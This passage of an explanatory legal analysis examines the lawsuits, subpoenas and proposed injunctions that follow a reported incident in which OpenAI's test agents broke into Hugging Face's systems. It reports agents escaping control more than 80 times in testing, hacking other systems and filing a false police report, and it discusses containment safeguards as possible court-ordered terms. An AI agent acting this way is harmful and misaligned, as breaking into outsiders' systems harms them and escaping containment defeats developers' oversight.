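| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Anyone with a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 | Proving that the company intended the access |
| Penal Code 502 | The owner or lessee of the computer or data | Proving that the company knew |
| Negligence | Anyone to whom the company owed a duty of care | Purely financial losses may not count |
| Private settlement | Anyone the company will negotiate with | The company can refuse |

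Hugging Face did not sue. It said it lacked the resources, and instead asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing. That may be sensible, since a lawsuit would mean spending years arguing about what OpenAI knew. Hugging Face also does business with the AI industry and may not want to fight one of its largest companies.

A private deal helps others much less. It produces no ruling that the next victim can cite, and the evidence can stay secret. Hugging Face's users, some of whom had private data on its servers, would have no say in the terms. But Hugging Face could probably still bring a hacking claim under federal law until July 2028 and under California law until July 2029, which gives OpenAI some reason to keep negotiating.

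### What the investigators can force a company to do

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that the company sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. But OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A state can ask a judge to enforce a subpoena, or sue and use discovery to get the records.

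Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. The state wants an injunction, an order to end the danger as a public nuisance, the surrender of profits and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer faces.

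That complaint may be fair, but saying that others do the same isn't much of a defence. The nuisance claim has better prospects here than Florida's might suggest, because California's courts have been more willing than Oklahoma's to apply nuisance law to companies' products. In 2017, for example, a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in older homes.

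The size of the penalty would depend on how the judge counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000. If each misleading statement to a member of the public counted, the total could be far higher. In 2022, Johnson & Johnson had to pay $302 million under similar Californian rules over its marketing of pelvic implants.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, has opened a congressional investigation. Congressional committees can demand documents and make people testify under oath, and anyone who refuses risks prosecution for contempt. Committees can also publish evidence and write laws, including the bills on blocking dangerous models, but they can't compensate a victim or order a company to stop a test. Hawley's party loses control of the Senate and its subpoenas in January 2027.

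### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, filed the first of two lawsuits by campaign groups on 29 September 2026. It sued OpenAI's operating company and its parent foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not taking action.

LASST neither owns nor leases Hugging Face's computers, so it cannot sue directly under section 502. It is instead using the Unfair Competition Law, which lets private claimants enforce other laws against businesses. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly caused its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, took data and introduced a "computer contaminant". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST argues that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law".

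To prove knowledge, LASST relies on events in the weeks before the attack. Its complaint says that OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. The attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses staff or officers of acting with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", which means deliberately avoiding the truth. LASST also cites California's section 1714.46, which stops OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously but does not prove what anyone at OpenAI knew.

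LASST also argues more broadly that it is unfair for OpenAI to leave outsiders with the costs of its unsafe decisions. Its complaint cites a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority.

LASST claims lost staff time as its injury. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST alleges in its complaint that staff took "dozens of hours" away from other projects to explain the attack to officials, campaigners and the public. They had given three briefings by the time LASST sued.

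It does not ask for damages. It asks the judge to bar OpenAI from three things:

- "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through AI agents it develops, deploys, modifies or uses
- "engaging in unlawful or unfair business practices"
- "knowingly employing an unfair business practice that threatens serious harm on the public"

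OpenAI calls the Hugging Face episode "a serious incident" but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on the lawsuit as of early December 2026.

### Four groups against five companies

The second lawsuit, filed in the same court on 12 November, goes much further. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer group Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their lawyers include Whitmer and Jason Harrow, whose firm also worked on the LASST case.

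Advocacy groups have sued large AI companies, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The groups say they have had to divert resources from planned work to deal with the harm these models could cause. The companies had not replied when the article appeared, and there seems to have been no ruling by early December.

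This case also rests on the Unfair Competition Law. The groups allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with the use of property, such as computer systems. Those phrases resemble California's definition of a nuisance. A private person can normally sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in some special way, which may explain why the groups sued under the Unfair Competition Law instead.

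The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites past incidents in which AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library in New Mexico, got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. The rest of its evidence concerns possible catastrophe and comes mostly from the companies' own statements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

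The statement to investors is the more useful of the two in court, because companies must be careful what they put in such documents, though they also have a reason to list every conceivable risk. The complaint also cites weaker quotations, such as Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who used the same remark when he sued OpenAI, thinks Altman was probably joking.

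### Why the law offers an order but no damages

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a judge can order a company to stop a practice and return money or property it took through that practice. In 2003, the California Supreme Court held that Korea Supply, a broker, could not use this law to recover a lost commission, because the money had never belonged to it. The broker would have earned more than $30 million if its client had won a South Korean military contract, but a rival won the contract, allegedly with bribes and sexual favours.

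A claimant under the Unfair Competition Law cannot win damages, but has much less to prove than in an ordinary lawsuit and usually does not have to show that the company meant to do wrong. Legislators wanted a quick way to stop bad practices. If claimants could also win damages this easily, they would have little reason to sue for negligence or fraud, which require more proof.

OpenAI never received the hours that LASST's staff lost, so it has nothing to give back. Even Hugging Face could not use this law to recover its repair costs. It would have to rely on section 502 or negligence. But a group that wins a case in the public interest can often recover its legal fees in California, which makes lawsuits like these possible for a small nonprofit.

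### Are a few dozen hours an injury?

OpenAI will probably argue first that LASST has not lost anything. LASST's purpose is to explain AI risks to regulators, so the company can say that the attack gave LASST work without taking any away. It can add that a group of lawyers who spent the summer studying the incident were preparing to sue, and time spent preparing a lawsuit does not count as a loss.

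The California Supreme Court's ruling on Aetna gives LASST a decent answer. The doctors' association in that case also relied on work close to its normal activities, and the court set no minimum loss. "Dozens" of hours may therefore be enough if timesheets show which projects LASST dropped and when it began planning the lawsuit.

The four groups may find this harder because they have to connect their lost time to what each of the five companies did. Hours spent on the Hugging Face attack are an injury from OpenAI, but their connection to Google is less obvious. Time spent warning people about future superhuman AI also looks more like ordinary campaigning. If a group could get standing by campaigning against something, the limits that California's voters imposed in 2004 would not mean much. But the case can probably go ahead as long as one of the four can show a real loss from each company.

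### Harm that has not happened yet

In May 2025, Hunt asked a federal court to bar OpenAI from offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted better safety measures. He explained in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he wanted a pause, not a permanent ban. OpenAI would have had to restore its promise to spend 20% of its computing on safety research, reform its governance and protect elections from manipulation. He argued that its products were defective and that the company had been negligent, had failed to warn people and was causing a public nuisance.

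The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* in September 2025. The judge found that the harms Hunt described, such as job losses and damage to Hawaiian culture, were things AI "could" or "may" do. They would affect him no differently from other residents, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI would also have left its competitors free to offer similar systems in the state.

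The judge let the Hawaii man file a new complaint, and he also asked for an injunction, according to Mealey's *Judge Wants OpenAI’s Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (2025). In October 2025, OpenAI answered that possible future harms were still not an injury, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man’s Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (2025). The case seems to have made little progress since.

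The 2026 cases avoid several of these problems. They are in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. The claimants cite actual break-ins and staff time they have already lost. The four groups also partly answer the point about competitors by suing five companies, although Chinese developers could carry on.

But standing is not enough to win an injunction. A California judge will also consider whether the unlawful conduct is likely to happen again. LASST can point to more than 80 losses of control. OpenAI can reply that it has changed its tests since July, and the judge would then have to decide whether the changes work.

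The harm the four groups can prove does not match the order they want. A series of break-ins is a much stronger reason to prohibit further break-ins than to stop a company from training a model on a sealed network. The groups reply that no reliable method of controlling these systems exists, so only a halt would protect the public. Their argument has some merit, because containment that looked adequate has failed before. But they need evidence that it will keep failing at all five companies, and statements about extinction do not provide that evidence.

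### Should a judge decide this?

OpenAI told the court in Hawaii that regulating AI was a "political question" for Congress and the president. The judge did not need to decide whether that was right, but she quoted another federal judge who remarked, when dismissing a complaint about AI's risks to humanity in 2024, that the claimants were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

This objection is weak against LASST. California's legislature has already outlawed breaking into computers, and judges routinely decide whether a company broke a law. Legislators can write an exception for AI companies running tests if they think the companies deserve one.

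The objection that courts shouldn't decide complicated policy is much stronger against a general halt. A judge in San Francisco would have to weigh cyberattacks and catastrophic risk against medical research, jobs and competition with China, using evidence from a handful of parties. Almost none of the people who use AI would have a say. California's courts sometimes decline Unfair Competition Law cases that would require them to settle complicated economic policy. The companies can also argue that the state already regulates them through SB 53, which requires safety plans and incident reports but lets them continue training.

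The groups can answer that a law requiring reports does not permit anyone to endanger the public, and that Congress has done very little. Judges have closed dangerous businesses as nuisances for centuries without waiting for a special statute. But a judge who closes a factory usually knows what it emits and who lives next door. In this case, experts disagree about the most serious harm, and the judge would have to halt almost a whole industry to prevent it.

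Florida's attorney general made a similar request on 28 September, asking a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The request is part of a lawsuit the state brought in June. Voters can at least remove an attorney general who gets this wrong. A state may also find it easier than a nonprofit to get an interim order. California, for example, normally requires private claimants to post a bond covering the defendant's losses, but exempts its own government. If a freeze cost the five companies a combined total of only $100 million a week, six months would cost $2.6 billion, which no campaign group could guarantee.

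### What exactly would the order forbid?

A court can hold a company in contempt only if its order made clear what the company had to do. LASST's second request, a ban on "unlawful or unfair business practices", would be too vague, because it would more or less just require OpenAI to obey the law. The company would not know what to change, and every future dispute about its business could become a dispute over contempt.

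The first request is more precise, but it forbids OpenAI only from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers or causing agents to do so. OpenAI says it did not know about the Hugging Face attack until the victim told it. If that is true, the order might not have covered the incident that led to the lawsuit. LASST presumably chose the word because section 502 uses it, and it would argue that OpenAI now knows what its agents do when it runs such tests. The parties would then have to argue again, at a contempt hearing, about what OpenAI knew, which is the hardest question in the case.

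An order about how OpenAI runs its tests would be easier to enforce than a general ban on hacking. The judge could require the company to keep models with dangerous hacking skills off the open internet, have someone watch the tests, stop a test when an agent gets out, and tell outsiders within a day if an agent has entered their systems. A court-appointed expert could check the records. Whitmer told Lotz that he hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models, and this kind of order seems more likely to do that.

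A ban on developing new models would be hard to define. Companies constantly retrain and adjust their existing models, sometimes to fix a security hole, and Google also uses a great many small models for tasks such as filtering spam. The judge would have to decide how much training makes a model new, perhaps by setting a limit on computing power, and then revise that limit as methods improved, which is closer to a regulator's work than a judge's.

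### Eleven days without training

OpenAI's pauses in training would make it harder for the companies to argue that a halt is impracticable. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. It had already announced a two-week pause of some training in August.

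OpenAI's pause shows that a leading developer can stop work on its best models for eleven days and survive. A company that has paused voluntarily will find it hard to persuade a judge that a short court-ordered pause would ruin it. But OpenAI chose when to stop, could start again when it liked, and did not have to prove to anyone else that it had stopped. An open-ended halt at five competing companies would be harder, because each would worry that the others were cheating. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow development if that became necessary. Their request suggests that those tools did not yet exist.

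The September pause also helps LASST's case. It came about two months after the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI had strong reason to be careful, and a model had still got further than it should have. OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A judge could write both safeguards into an injunction. OpenAI could not easily call them vague or impossible, but it could argue that an order is unnecessary because it already uses both. LASST would answer that a company can drop a voluntary safeguard when it becomes inconvenient, and that outsiders might not find out until an agent was in their systems.
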